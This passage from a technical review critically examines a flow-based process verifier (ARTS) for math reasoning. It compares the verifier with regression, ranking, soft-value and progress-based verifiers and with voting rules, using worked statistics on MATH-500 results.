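If a prefix has two finished children, one correct and one wrong, its target flow is 10.1. If it has only one child, its target is that child's flow. The last term, L_leaf, fits the predicted flow of each finished trace to its reward, and λ sets this term's weight.

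Bengio and colleagues introduced the logarithms in the original flow networks because flows near the start of a tree can be exponentially larger than flows near the end, which would cause numerical problems for a neural network.

The first term is a regression loss, since it squares the difference between a predicted number and a target. Tiapkin and colleagues show that a standard loss for training flow networks closely matches an existing regression method from reinforcement learning. Like any discriminative verifier, the ARTS verifier reads a prefix and outputs a number directly. It differs from the pointwise baseline mainly in its targets, which are sums of the children's scores.

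The theory of flow networks relies on two conditions that do not hold here. Conservation has to cover all the children of a prefix, but ARTS uses only the observed ones. The training traces must also come from a sampler that can produce every possible trace. Hong and colleagues sample at temperature 0.6, which makes likely words more likely, and with a top-p setting of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely words that together reach 95% probability. Suppose the next word has two options, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The temperature changes them to 97.5% and 2.5%. If the sampler applies top-p after the temperature, as is common, it then drops the second word, and a correct solution that continues with that word would never appear in the training data.

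### Does a partial sum keep the ranking?

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that adding up only the observed children underestimates the flow, but they argue that the result is still a "Ranking-Preserving Lower Bound". It is a lower bound because all rewards are positive, so leaving out endings can only reduce the sum. They expect the ranking to hold because one correct ending adds 10 to the sum, while ten wrong ones together add only 1. They argue that a dead end stays at the noise level however many children the sample misses, because every ending below it has a reward of only 0.1.

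A lower bound on each of two numbers does not determine which number is larger. Suppose one prefix leads to a correct answer 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. If the researchers observe one ending of each, the flows are equal 79% of the time. If they observe one ending of the better prefix and ten of the worse one, the worse prefix has the higher flow 84% of the time. This usually happens because the better prefix's only ending is wrong, which gives it a flow of 0.1, while the worse prefix has a flow of at least 1 even if all ten of its endings are wrong.

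A few small trees show how the sum and the average can disagree.

| Observed endings | Correct endings | Share correct | Average reward | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 1.09 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 10 | 10.0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The sum ranks a prefix that succeeded once in ten attempts above a prefix that succeeded in its only attempt. A single success is weak evidence, but a cautious estimate, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, still gives 67% for the prefix with one ending and 17% for the prefix with ten. The worse prefix gets a higher sum because the researchers sampled more of its endings. The row with 101 wrong endings contradicts the argument about dead ends, though few prefixes in the ARTS data would have that many observed endings.

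Ranking 10.9 above 10 would do no harm if the tree were fixed and the search could explore all of it. Both prefixes lead to at least one correct ending, and a search that kept following the child with the highest flow would find one. Hong and colleagues derive their result for such a fixed tree in an appendix. But when they use the verifier in a search, the generator has to write new continuations, and those it writes from a prefix with a 10% success rate will fail nine times out of ten.

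The number of observed endings varies widely in the training data. In a ten-step trace with branches at half of the intermediate steps, the first step has 5.5 observed endings on average and the ninth has 1.5. A prefix inside an added branch has exactly one. The same words can therefore have a high target flow in an original trace and a low one in a branch.

The verifier cannot distinguish these cases, because its only input is the text. A verifier that generalises well would learn something like an average over them, and much of the accidental variation would cancel out. Comparing prefixes at the same depth, as beam search does, also removes the effect of depth. A search that compared prefixes of different lengths by their exact flows would tend to favour short ones, because a prefix never has less flow than any of its continuations.

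The expected length of the rest of the solution still makes a difference, since a longer solution gives the researchers more places to add branches. If a prefix has n observed endings and success rate p, its expected flow is

$$n\,(0.1+9.9\,p)$$

Suppose two openings are equally long. The first leads to short solutions with an average of 3 observed endings, and succeeds 20% of the time. The second leads to long solutions with an average of 10, and succeeds 10% of the time. Their expected flows are 6.2 and 10.9, so the sum favours the opening that is half as likely to succeed. A trained verifier will not reproduce these numbers exactly, because its loss averages logarithms, but the extra branches push its scores in the same direction. This might help on problems that need long solutions, but the benefit would come from favouring longer solutions rather than from recognising correct reasoning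 better.

### The same target as ordinary regression

Hong and colleagues also claim that choosing the next prefix s′ with the highest flow is equivalent to choosing the one with the highest expected correctness under the generator:

$$\arg\max_{s'}F(s')\iff\arg\max_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{future correctness}\mid s'\big]$$

The right-hand side is the success rate p, and ordinary regression and ranking losses already order prefixes by it.

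If every candidate has the same number of observed endings, the sum is the average multiplied by a constant. A perfect flow verifier and a perfect regression verifier then rank all candidates alike, so flow cannot keep a path that regression would discard. If the numbers of endings differ, the rankings can differ, but this is partly because of how often the researchers branched each prefix. The theory does not show in either case that flow protects rare correct paths better than regression does.

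Flow training could still work better in practice, since two losses with the same ideal ranking can lead to different errors when data are limited. Conservation may help reduce these errors. Rohatgi and colleagues derived bounds for scores that average over the generator's continuations, and showed that consistent scores keep errors at intermediate steps from adding up. This independently supports tying the scores of neighbouring prefixes together, though it applies to averages as much as to sums.

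### Rare successes in the training data

The full flow would count a rare correct ending in full, but the verifier can only learn from endings the generator has written. With five observed endings, a prefix with a 1% success rate has the same observed flow as a dead end, 0.5, in 95% of cases. Rollout labels give such prefixes a false zero for the same reason.

When the sample includes a correct ending, the sum weights it heavily. Adding rewards before taking the logarithm could also make the loss more sensitive to differences between low success rates. But the sum has an effect only where a prefix has at least two observed children. If all traces have ten steps, about one prefix in six has two or more, counting the prefixes inside the added branches. At the others, the target is the log flow of the only child.

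Suppose the verifier scores finished traces exactly but cannot predict from the last prefix before the final answer which ones will be correct. It should give a prefix with a 10% success rate a clearly higher score than one with a 1% success rate. If it learned the logarithm of the average reward, the two scores would differ by 1.70. With a single observed ending per prefix, the best predictions differ by only 0.41, because the loss averages the logarithms of individual rewards. With two endings per prefix, they differ by 0.67. Branching to a second ending therefore makes the scores more sensitive to low success rates, but the difference is still far below 1.70.

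Flow training can also neglect rare successes for lack of examples. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, divide the training traces into those that end in easily reached regions, A, and those that end in regions that are hard to reach, B. If Q is the share of training traces in each region, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L]=Q(A)\,\mathbb{E}[L\mid A]+Q(B)\,\mathbb{E}[L\mid B]$$

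Once the model has learned the easy regions, only the second term is left, and it is multiplied by Q(B). If one training trace in a thousand reaches the hard regions, even large errors there contribute little to the loss. In tests on artificial problems, a single flow network stopped improving after it had learned the easy regions. Adding networks trained on the reward the earlier ones had missed reduced the error further.

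Dall'Antonia and colleagues mainly study models that learn from their own samples, so they visit a neglected region less and less. The ARTS generator stays fixed, which prevents this decline, but correct traces on hard problems remain as rare as they were at the start, even with a logarithmic loss.

### The million-fold amplification

Hong and colleagues argue that tree search also makes rare correct traces much easier to find. Suppose the generator has a small probability q of proposing the correct next step. If it proposes K candidates for that step, the correct one is among them with probability about Kq. Over H steps, this raises the probability of finding the whole trace by a factor of about K^H. For K = 4 and H = 10, that is 4^10, or about a million.

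To get this factor, the search has to keep and extend every proposal, which produces about a million finished traces. A million independent samples would contain the rare trace just as often on average. But the tree's traces share their early steps, so it needs about 1.4 million generated steps, 7.5 times fewer than the roughly 10.5 million needed for independent samples.

Shared steps also make the tree less reliable. If the correct step has a probability of 1/4 at each of ten steps, a million independent traces include the correct one 63% of the time. The full tree includes it only about 20% of the time, even when the search extends repeated proposals separately. Correct traces come in clusters because they share early steps, so a tree that misses a correct step early on contains none of them.

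The approximation behind the factor is accurate only when Kq is well below 1, but then the probability of finding the trace remains tiny even after the amplification. With q = 5% at each of ten steps, that probability rises from about one in ten trillion to one in ten million.

A solution probably more often contains one unlikely step and several routine ones. Suppose the generator writes "put Ana in any chair" 5% of the time and always completes the solution correctly from there. Proposing four first steps raises the chance of finding the solution from 5% to 19%, a little less than a factor of four. Adding proposals at later steps doesn't help, because the generator already gets those steps right.

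Beam search makes a large tree feasible to search by discarding most of it, so a rare solution can also be lost if the verifier mistakenly scores it too low at any step.

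## What the flow-based verifier's experiments show

Hong and colleagues compared their flow-trained verifier, ARTS, with two discriminative verifiers on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. One discriminative verifier was trained by pointwise regression with squared error, and the other by pairwise ranking with the Bradley-Terry loss. Qwen-2.5-7B generated 16 independent solutions to each problem, and each verifier selected the solution it scored highest.

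All three verifiers started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and learned from the same branched solutions to MATH training problems. Training adjusted only about 0.3% of the parameters. This comparison isolates the effect of the loss much better than those between discriminative and generative verifiers.

### Four problems out of 500

The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the verifier chooses among 2, 4, 8 or 16 solutions.

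| Verifier | 2 solutions | 4 solutions | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow (ARTS) | 66.0 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 74.6 |
| Pointwise | 67.1 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 73.8 |
| Pairwise | 63.6 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 67.4 |

With 2, 4 or 8 solutions, the pointwise verifier was ahead of the flow verifier by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. With 16, the largest number tried, the flow verifier solved 373 problems and the pointwise verifier 369. Hong and colleagues take this crossover as a sign that flow has "stronger scaling laws", but the evidence is a lead of four problems. Runs with 32 or 64 solutions would have shown whether the lead grows.

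MATH sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. The next table turns the published percentages for each level into numbers of problems.

| Level | Problems | Single attempts correct | Pairwise solved | Pointwise solved | Flow solved | Flow minus pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 43 | 81.7% | 40 | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| 2 | 90 | 71.1% | 74 | 81 | 79 | −2 |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 79 | 91 | 90 | −1 |
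| 4 | 128 | 55.3% | 82 | 93 | 99 | +6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 134 | 32.2% | 62 | 64 | 67 | +3 |

Flow solved nine more problems than pointwise regression on levels 4 and 5 and five fewer on levels 1 to 3, a net lead of four that amounts to a statistical tie. The comparison depends only on problems that exactly one verifier solved, and there must be at least 14 of those. If the verifiers were equally good, 14 such problems would split 9 to 5 or more unevenly 42% of the time. If there were more than 14, a net lead of four would be even weaker evidence of a difference.

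The flow verifier's lead on hard problems fits Hong and colleagues' theory better, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many hard problems only the pointwise verifier solved. If there were none, chance would produce a result this lopsided only 0.4% of the time. If there were five or more, it would do so at least 6% of the time. Most of the lead also comes from level 4, where the generator is right on more than half of its attempts. Correct solutions are usually plentiful there, so a lead at that level is weak evidence about how the verifiers compare when correct solutions are rare.

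Hong and colleagues also suggest that flow suits branching problems, such as those in counting and probability, while pointwise regression suits more linear work, such as number theory. In counting and probability, flow solved 30 of 38 problems and pointwise regression solved 28. In number theory, flow solved 50 of 62 and pointwise regression solved 54. These differences are small and could easily be due to chance.

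The pairwise verifier, by contrast, solved 36 fewer problems than the flow verifier, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But it also solved 32 fewer than the pointwise verifier, which is discriminative too. In this experiment, the difference between the two discriminative losses was eight times the difference between pointwise regression and flow, which was only 4 problems. This fits poorly with an argument that treats regression and ranking as one kind of objective with one fault.

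### How reinforcement learning loses rare solutions

The most striking result in the paper comes from a smaller set of problems, which Hong and colleagues picked using a generator trained by reinforcement learning. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had trained ten open models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, with GRPO, which samples a group of solutions to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

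Hong and colleagues argue that such training squeezes out rare correct solutions, because the probabilities of all solutions must add up to 1. Their Proposition 1 considers a solution τ that does not appear in the sampled group. The update leaves its raw score unchanged but raises the scores of the rewarded solutions, so its probability falls:

$$\pi_{k+1}(\tau)=\frac{\pi_k(\tau)}{1+\alpha_k},\qquad \alpha_k=\sum_{\tau'\ \text{sampled}}\pi_k(\tau')\left(e^{R(\tau')/\beta}-1\right)$$

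Here π_k is the probability before the update, R is the reward and β controls the size of the update. If the sampled correct solutions hold 10% of the probability and the update doubles their weight, α is 0.1, and every unsampled solution becomes 9% less likely. A rare solution is seldom sampled, so its probability usually falls. The proposition assumes that an update changes the weights of only the sampled solutions, but updating a real network also changes the probabilities of similar solutions. To test the account, Hong and colleagues looked at the two least likely correct solutions to each problem and report that training suppresses them.

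Other groups have found the same effect, though it depends heavily on the set-up. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the chance that an update changes the model without the group containing any solution of some rare correct kind. If μ is the chance that a solution is correct, τ the chance that it is of the rare correct kind, and N the group size, that chance is

$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N$$

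With μ = 50% and τ = 5%, it is 45% for groups of 2, 66% for groups of 8 and 19% for groups of 32. Small groups often contain only right or only wrong solutions, so the model learns nothing from them, while large groups usually include at least one solution of the rarer kind.

Their measurements on Qwen2.5-7B follow this pattern. Before training, the model solved 70.5% of problems at least once in 256 attempts, averaged over six mathematical benchmarks. After GRPO, the figure was 75.0% with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32. The likelihood of correct solutions that the original model rarely wrote also fell most with groups of 8, the size Zeng and colleagues used. *ReCo* (2026) also finds a shift towards correct solutions that the original model already favours.

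However, the losses may be small on MATH-500. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with GRPO. On MATH-500, coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) at 16 attempts rose from 82.0% to 95.1%. In a separate study of 3,000 problems, coverage at 256 attempts fell by 39 points on the problems that the original model solved on fewer than 10% of its attempts but had a fair chance of solving within 256. But Zeng and colleagues found that coverage rose for Mistral-Small-24B, by 13 to 30 points at every number of attempts they tried, up to 128.

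Hong and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and rely on a verifier, an approach they see as complementary to reinforcement learning. Zhou instead changed the training and kept most of the rare solutions. On problems where the original model failed all eight attempts, Zhou's method does nothing except keep the new model close to the original. This cut the number of hard but solvable problems lost in training from 654 to 91.

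### One problem against four

Hong and colleagues selected the MATH-500 problems that the reinforcement-trained model failed on all 16 attempts. For each problem, they had the verifiers choose among 16 solutions by the original Qwen-2.5-7B. The flow verifier chose a correct solution for 6.9% of these problems, and the pointwise and pairwise verifiers did so for 1.7% each. Choosing at random would have given a correct solution for 2.7%. Hong and colleagues conclude that discriminative objectives "actively penalize valid but rare logic".

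These percentages fit a set of 58 problems, of which the flow verifier solved four and each of the others solved one. I inferred the size, but few other sizes are possible. The next size that fits is 116. If the reinforcement-trained model had failed completely on 116 problems, it would have needed to get the remaining problems right on 97% of its attempts to reach its overall accuracy of 74.7%.

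Even a perfect verifier would have solved only 11 of the 58 problems, because the generator wrote no correct solution to the other 47. This count follows from Hong and colleagues' report that flow closed 25.8% of the gap between random choice and a perfect verifier. Random choice scored 2.7%, which corresponds to 25 correct solutions among the 928 that the generator wrote.

The comparison therefore rests on 11 problems. Choosing at random would solve 1.6 of them on average and one or none about half of the time, so a verifier that solves one has not done noticeably worse than chance. The claim that discriminative verifiers actively suppress rare solutions is based on this shortfall of 0.6 problems. The Level 5 results are evidence against the claim, since the two discriminative verifiers scored 46.3% and 47.8% there, compared with 32.2% for the generator's single attempts.

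The four problems that the flow verifier solved are somewhat better evidence. Random choice would solve four or more about 6% of the time if the correct solutions were spread evenly over the 11 problems, and less often if they were not. This suggests that the flow verifier beats chance, but it does not establish that it beats the other verifiers. In the case most favourable to it, the flow verifier solved the same problem as a rival plus three more. If two equally good verifiers differed on three problems, one of them would solve all three 25% of the time.

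It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning removed the model's ability to solve these 11 problems. The original model solved 88.6% of MATH-500, or 443 problems, at least once in 16 attempts. If the trained model failed every attempt on 58 problems, it solved 442, including 10 that the original model had not solved. Two batches of attempts from the same model would also differ somewhat in which problems they solved, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

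### Rare solutions without a rival

A second test by Hong and colleagues bears more directly on cases where correct solutions are rare. It used only the problems with one or two correct solutions out of 16, such as the seating puzzle. The flow verifier picked a correct solution on 27.0% of these problems, compared with 8.5% for random choice.

The smallest set that fits both percentages has 63 problems, of which the verifier solved 17. Chance would give about five, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. The verifier can evidently recognise many correct solutions even when nearly all the others are wrong.

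On counting and probability problems, the same test gave 60% compared with 7.5%, which Hong and colleagues present as an eightfold improvement. Those figures are consistent with a set of five problems, three of which were solved.

The comparison gives no figure for the pointwise or pairwise verifier. Both had already scored the same 500 problems, so Hong and colleagues could have calculated these figures without a new experiment. A verifier doesn't have to be flow-based to beat chance threefold. The imaginary verifier that accepts 80% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones would find a lone correct solution among 16 about 41% of the time. The pointwise verifier could well have matched or beaten the flow-based verifier's 27.0%. If it did, the central claim about rare solutions would fail on the problems chosen to test it.

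### Different ways of scoring a solution

The three verifiers also scored complete solutions differently. Hong and colleagues ranked solutions by the flow after the last step for the flow-based verifier, but by the lowest step score for the pointwise and pairwise verifiers. This difference could account for much of the pattern in the results.

Suppose a pointwise verifier gave the exact success rate at every step. A correct solution to the seating puzzle would end with a score of 1 and a wrong one with 0. If the generator succeeds only 5% of the time after "put Ana in any chair", that step gets 0.05, which becomes the correct solution's lowest score. The correct solution would beat the wrong ones by 1 if ranked by the last step, but by only 0.05 if ranked by the lowest-scoring step. An error of 0.1 in a single score can therefore reverse the order when ranking by the lowest-scoring step,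 but not when ranking by the last.

On an easy problem, where every step of a correct solution has a success rate of at least 60%, the lowest-step rule still leaves the correct solution a lead of 0.6. The rule therefore handicaps a pointwise verifier mainly when success is rare. Even if flow training had no benefit, the pointwise verifier could therefore do well on easy problems and fall behind on hard ones, which is roughly what happened.

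Such effects can exceed the 0.8-point difference between flow and pointwise regression. When Zhang and colleagues switched a Math-Shepherd verifier from the last step's score to the product of all step scores, its average accuracy on three Chinese benchmarks changed by 2.1 points.

The lowest-step rule suits the pairwise verifier even less. The verifier's training only compares continuations of the same prefix, so the loss doesn't put scores from different forks on a common scale. But the lowest-step rule compares steps at different depths, and then compares solutions that may share no steps. The network's shared weights may make the scores somewhat consistent, though the loss doesn't require it. This mismatch between training and use could explain why the pairwise verifier gained only 1.2 points when the number of solutions rose from 4 to 16.

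### A flow score without any flow

A finished solution has no continuations to add up, so its target is its reward, which is 10 if it is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. These rewards are right-or-wrong labels on a different scale, so the solution most likely to be correct should still get the highest score.

The score that ARTS uses in these experiments is therefore discriminative, because it is trained by regression on right-or-wrong outcomes, the same kind of label Cobbe and colleagues used to train their verifier. The ARTS verifier was also trained to predict the flow of unfinished solutions, and this may have improved its judgement of finished ones, since the same network does both. Such an improvement would be useful evidence that predicting flow is good training, but it would be little evidence about whether summing over continuations preserves promising paths.

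To separate these possibilities, Hong and colleagues could have run a simple control in which they trained the same network on the finished solutions alone, without the flow term, and ranked by the last score as before. If this verifier had also solved about 373 problems, the flow objective would have contributed nothing to the result.

The argument for flow is about search, where a low score can make the system permanently discard an unfinished solution. But in these experiments the generator finished every solution before a verifier chose among them, so no verifier could discard an unfinished solution that could still have become correct. Hong and colleagues report no results for beam search or any other search that uses intermediate flows. Their argument that tree search can make rare solutions about a million times easier to find also remains untested.

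### Baselines that are hard to interpret

The main results include a score of 73.9% for the original generator with 16 solutions and no trained verifier. If that score came from majority voting, which needs no training, then the flow verifier beat majority voting by only 0.7 points, and the pointwise verifier scored slightly below it.

Hong and colleagues describe the row as both "random sampling" and an upper bound for search, but it can't be either. Picking one of 16 solutions at random gives the same 57.7% as writing a single solution, and the upper bound with 16 solutions is 88.6%. With two or four solutions, the pointwise verifier scores above the row's supposed upper bound.

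The 73.9% could be a majority voting result, but the 63.6% reported for two solutions in the same row doesn't fit voting with random tie-breaks. Two solutions either agree or tie, so accuracy should be 57.7%, the same as with one solution. A different tie-breaking rule might explain the difference. Without knowing the method, the row doesn't establish whether any of the three verifiers improves on simple voting.

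Hong and colleagues also present ARTS as matching reinforcement learning, with 74.6% accuracy against 74.7%. But ARTS uses 16 solutions per problem and a verifier, while the reinforcement-trained model uses a single solution. They give no result for the reinforcement-trained model with 16 solutions and a verifier. If that model does solve 442 of the 500 problems at least once in 16 attempts, a perfect verifier would raise its accuracy from 74.7% to 88.4%, which is almost the same as the original model's ceiling.

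Results for these models also vary a good deal between papers. Zeng and colleagues report 78.2% on MATH-500 for their trained Qwen-2.5-7B, 3.5 points more than Hong and colleagues measured. For the original model, Hong and colleagues report 57.7%, Zeng and colleagues 64.6% and Zhou 34.5%. Zeng and colleagues always took the original model's most likely next word, which explains part of the difference. But Zhou's figure is far lower than Hong and colleagues' even though both used the same sampling temperature and top-p setting, so other details, such as the prompt and the program that extracts the final answer, can also change how rare correct solutions are. A problem with one correct solution in 16 under one set-up might have five in 16 under another.

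Results also vary between training runs. The accuracy of Zhou's GRPO-trained models on MATH-500 had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across three runs that differed only in random seed. Those models were generators, and a small verifier may vary more or less. Hong and colleagues report one figure per verifier, with no measure of spread, so a second run could plausibly reverse a lead of 0.8 points.

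### Comparisons still missing

Several of the gaps would take little work to fill, because the solutions and scores already exist. Ranking solutions by their last step's score and by their lowest step's score, for all three verifiers, would show how much the scoring rule matters. Reporting the pointwise and pairwise results on the problems with one or two correct solutions would test the main claim directly. Listing the problems each verifier solved would show how strong the nine-problem lead on levels 4 and 5 is.

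Other comparisons need new runs: a verifier trained only on finished solutions, several training seeds, harder problems, and beam search guided by each verifier with the same amount of generated text. The beam search comparison matters most for the theory because it is the only one in which flow could keep an unfinished solution from being discarded.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares reward models on MATH-500, using six generators and 8 to 128 solutions per problem. For each process reward model, it takes the score at the solution's final step. It also uses the models to guide beam search, keeping four prefixes and varying the number of continuations.

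No independent replication of the ARTS experiments seems to have appeared by late 2026. Later work has mostly applied flow to the generator instead. *FlowBalance* (2026) and Liu and colleagues' GFlowRL method both train the generator with flow objectives to keep its solutions diverse, so they do not test whether flow makes a better verifier.

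## Other ways to pool evidence across continuations and samples

Flow adds up rewards over the observed continuations of a prefix. Researchers have also tried averaging these rewards on a different scale, measuring how much each step changes the chance of success, and combining the scores or answers of finished traces. One of these scores is almost the same as flow.

### Soft values

Between soft rollout labels (the share of successes) and hard ones (any success at all) lies a label that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who trained the Qwen verifiers.) They start from a form of reinforcement learning in which the generator earns a reward r for each trace but pays a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. The larger the parameter η, the weaker the penalty. They define the value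 of a prefix s as

$$V_\eta(s)=\frac{1}{\eta}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta r}\,\big|\,s\big]$$

where the average runs over the original generator's continuations. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this becomes

$$V_\eta(s)=\frac{1}{\eta}\,\ln\!\big(1+(e^{\eta}-1)\,p\big)$$

The soft value V always increases with the success rate p, so exact soft values rank prefixes in the same order as p. As η approaches zero, V approaches p. As η grows without limit, V approaches 1 for every viable prefix and stays at 0 for every dead end.

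Another increasing function of p is the chance of at least one success in several tries. The table compares the two transformations.

| Success rate p | Soft value, η = 2 | Soft value, η = 10 | Success in 4 tries | Success in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.93 | 94% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.77 | 34% | 81% |
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.54 | 4% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.31 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

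Every column ranks the prefixes in the same order, but the spacing matters when a verifier makes mistakes. An error of 0.1 can easily swap prefixes scored 0.10 and 0.01, but not prefixes scored 0.81 and 0.15. Spreading out low success rates can therefore make them easier to learn. However, as with hard labels, high success rates become hard to tell apart.

The soft value is also closely related to flow. Hong and colleagues reward a correct trace 100 times as much as a wrong one, which corresponds to η = ln 100 ≈ 4.6. With that η, 0.1 times e^(ηV) equals 0.1 + 9.9p, which is the expected flow of a prefix divided by its number of observed endings. So the soft value is a log flow that doesn't depend on how often the researchers branched each prefix. The experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues may also test the logarithmic part of the flow idea better than the ARTS experiments do, because they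 average 16 completions of each step before taking the logarithm, whereas most prefixes in the ARTS data have only one observed child.

Sixteen completions are still few when successes are rare. At p = 1%, all 16 fail 85% of the time, which gives a label of 0. A single success gives a label of 0.72 at η = 10. The average label is about 0.11, far below the exact soft value of 0.54, so at large η the method behaves much like hard labelling.

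To compare soft, hard and in-between labels, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the same model on each with the same cross-entropy loss. One generator, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, solved 29.4% of MATH-500 problems in single attempts. When a 3-billion-parameter verifier chose among 64 of its solutions, accuracy was 41.9% with the in-between labels, 41.1% with hard labels and 40.2% with soft ones. The standard deviation over five runs was about one point, so only the advantage over soft labels is fairly convincing. They had also compared several values of η on the same benchmarks, which favours the method with η to adjust.

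The best η was 1 or 2 on MATH and 15 on the easier grade-school problems. If the benefit came from magnifying differences between low success rates, the larger η should have worked better on the harder problems. Perhaps noise prevented this, since at large η one lucky completion is enough to give a bad step a high label.

### Progress under a helper

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score the change that a step makes instead of the position it reaches. They measure this change with a second policy, which they call a prover and which is easier to think of as a helper. If Q(s) is the helper's chance of finishing a prefix s correctly, then a step from s to s′ makes progress

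$$A(s\to s')=Q(s')-Q(s)$$

During beam search, each new prefix gets the generator's own success rate plus a multiple α of this progress.

Their usual helper samples K attempts from the generator and returns the one that an outcome-trained verifier scores highest. If the verifier makes no mistakes, the helper succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows how much progress three steps make, in percentage points, for different values of K.

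| The step raises p from | One attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | +9 | +30 | +69 |
| 10% to 50% | +40 | +59 | +3 |
| 50% to 90% | +40 | +6 | 0 |

A helper that almost always succeeds or almost always fails cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, best-of-4 made a better helper than best-of-2 or best-of-32. A helper can also be weaker than the generator. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the 9-billion one was a better helper than the 27-billion model itself. The right K for a best-of-K helper depends on how rare success is. The contrast between success rates of 10% and 50% is greatest at K = 3, and the contrast between 1% and 10% at about K = 25, so any single helper is a compromise between easy and hard problems.

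Unlike soft values, progress can change the order of prefixes. Suppose one prefix has fallen from a 50% success rate to 45%, while another has risen from 5% to 25%. The first ranks higher by success rate. But with a best-of-4 helper and α = 1, the first scores 0.45 − 0.03 = 0.42 and the second scores 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75, so the search keeps the second prefix when it would otherwise have dropped it.

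This protection doesn't apply to first steps. They all start from the same problem, so subtracting the helper's earlier chance of success doesn't change their ranking, and "put Ana in any chair" is still ranked by its success rate. The bonus also lasts only one step. If the second prefix in the example continues with a routine step that leaves its success rate at 25%, it gets no bonus for that step and may drop out then.

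Setlur and colleagues nevertheless report that beam search with this score was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome-trained verifier, and needed 1.5 to 5 times less compute. It also had higher coverage than both beam search on success rates alone and independent sampling. By contrast, Yu and colleagues had found that ordinary beam search, at 32 solutions, failed on many problems that independent sampling solved. Setlur and colleagues trained their verifiers with cross-entropy on rollout results, so these are discriminative verifiers of the kind Hong and colleagues criticise. Changing what the verifier predicts improved the search even though the kind of loss stayed the same.

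### Combining the step scores of one trace

A process reward model scores each step of a finished trace, but best-of-N selection requires a single score per trace. The usual ways to combine the step scores are to take their minimum, product or mean, or to use only the last one. The right choice depends on what the step scores estimate.

If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is the chance that the whole trace is correct. If the scores are success rates, the last score is a better choice than the lowest score or the product, because a hard first step lowers both of those even when the trace is correct. This may have hurt the pointwise verifier's results in the ARTS experiments.

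Suppose one verifier estimates success rates. It scores the three steps of a correct solution to a seating problem 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9, and the three steps of a wrong but familiar-looking solution 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Suppose another verifier estimates whether each step is correct. It scores all three steps of a correct solution 0.9, and the steps of a solution with an error in the second step 0.95, 0.2 and 0.95.

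| Rule | Success rates: correct trace | Success rates: wrong trace | Step correctness: correct trace | Step correctness: wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.05 | **0.30** | **0.90** | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.02 | **0.04** | **0.73** | 0.18 |
| Mean | **0.48** | 0.33 | **0.90** | 0.70 |
| Last | **0.90** | 0.40 | 0.90 | **0.95** |

Ranking traces by their lowest score or by the product of their scores selects the wrong trace when the scores are success rates, and ranking by the last score does so when they are step-correctness scores. Ranking by the mean selects the right trace in both examples but would miss a single serious error in a long solution.

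In practice, the choice of rule often matters less. Cinquin and colleagues tried six rules with the Qwen verifier on eight solutions per problem. Over their 23 benchmarks, the last score gave 72.7% accuracy, the lowest score 72.2%, the mean 72.1% and the product 72.0%, with no significant differences among them. The other two rules were clearly worse, and both fell below the 71.4% that majority voting reached without a verifier. Taking the highest score gave 68.8%, since one good step can hide an error elsewhere, and adding the scores gave 67.6%, since a sum favors solutions with more steps.

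The half-point gap between the last and lowest scores is small, but the flow verifier's lead over pointwise regression was also only 0.8 points. The gap could well be wider for a verifier trained only on success rates, which the Qwen verifier was not.

### Votes and weighted votes

Another way to pool evidence is to group traces by their final answer. Majority voting counts the traces in each group. Score-weighted voting adds up their verifier scores instead and returns the answer with the highest total. Flow is also a sum over traces, but over those that share a beginning.

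Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared these rules with a hybrid called pessimistic verification. It takes the average score of the traces that give an answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with little support:

$$\text{score}(a)=\bar r_a-\alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a+1}$$

Here n_a is the number of traces that end in answer a, r̄_a is their average score, and N is the total number of traces. With α = 0 the rule uses only the average score, and with a very large α it becomes majority voting. They found that α = 0.5 worked well.

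Take six traces, of which one is correct and scores 0.9. The other five agree on a wrong answer and score 0.3 each.

| Rule | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Rule returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 5 | wrong |
| Score-weighted vote | 0.9 | 1.5 | wrong |
| Best-of-N | 0.9 | 0.3 | correct |
| Pessimistic, α = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | correct |

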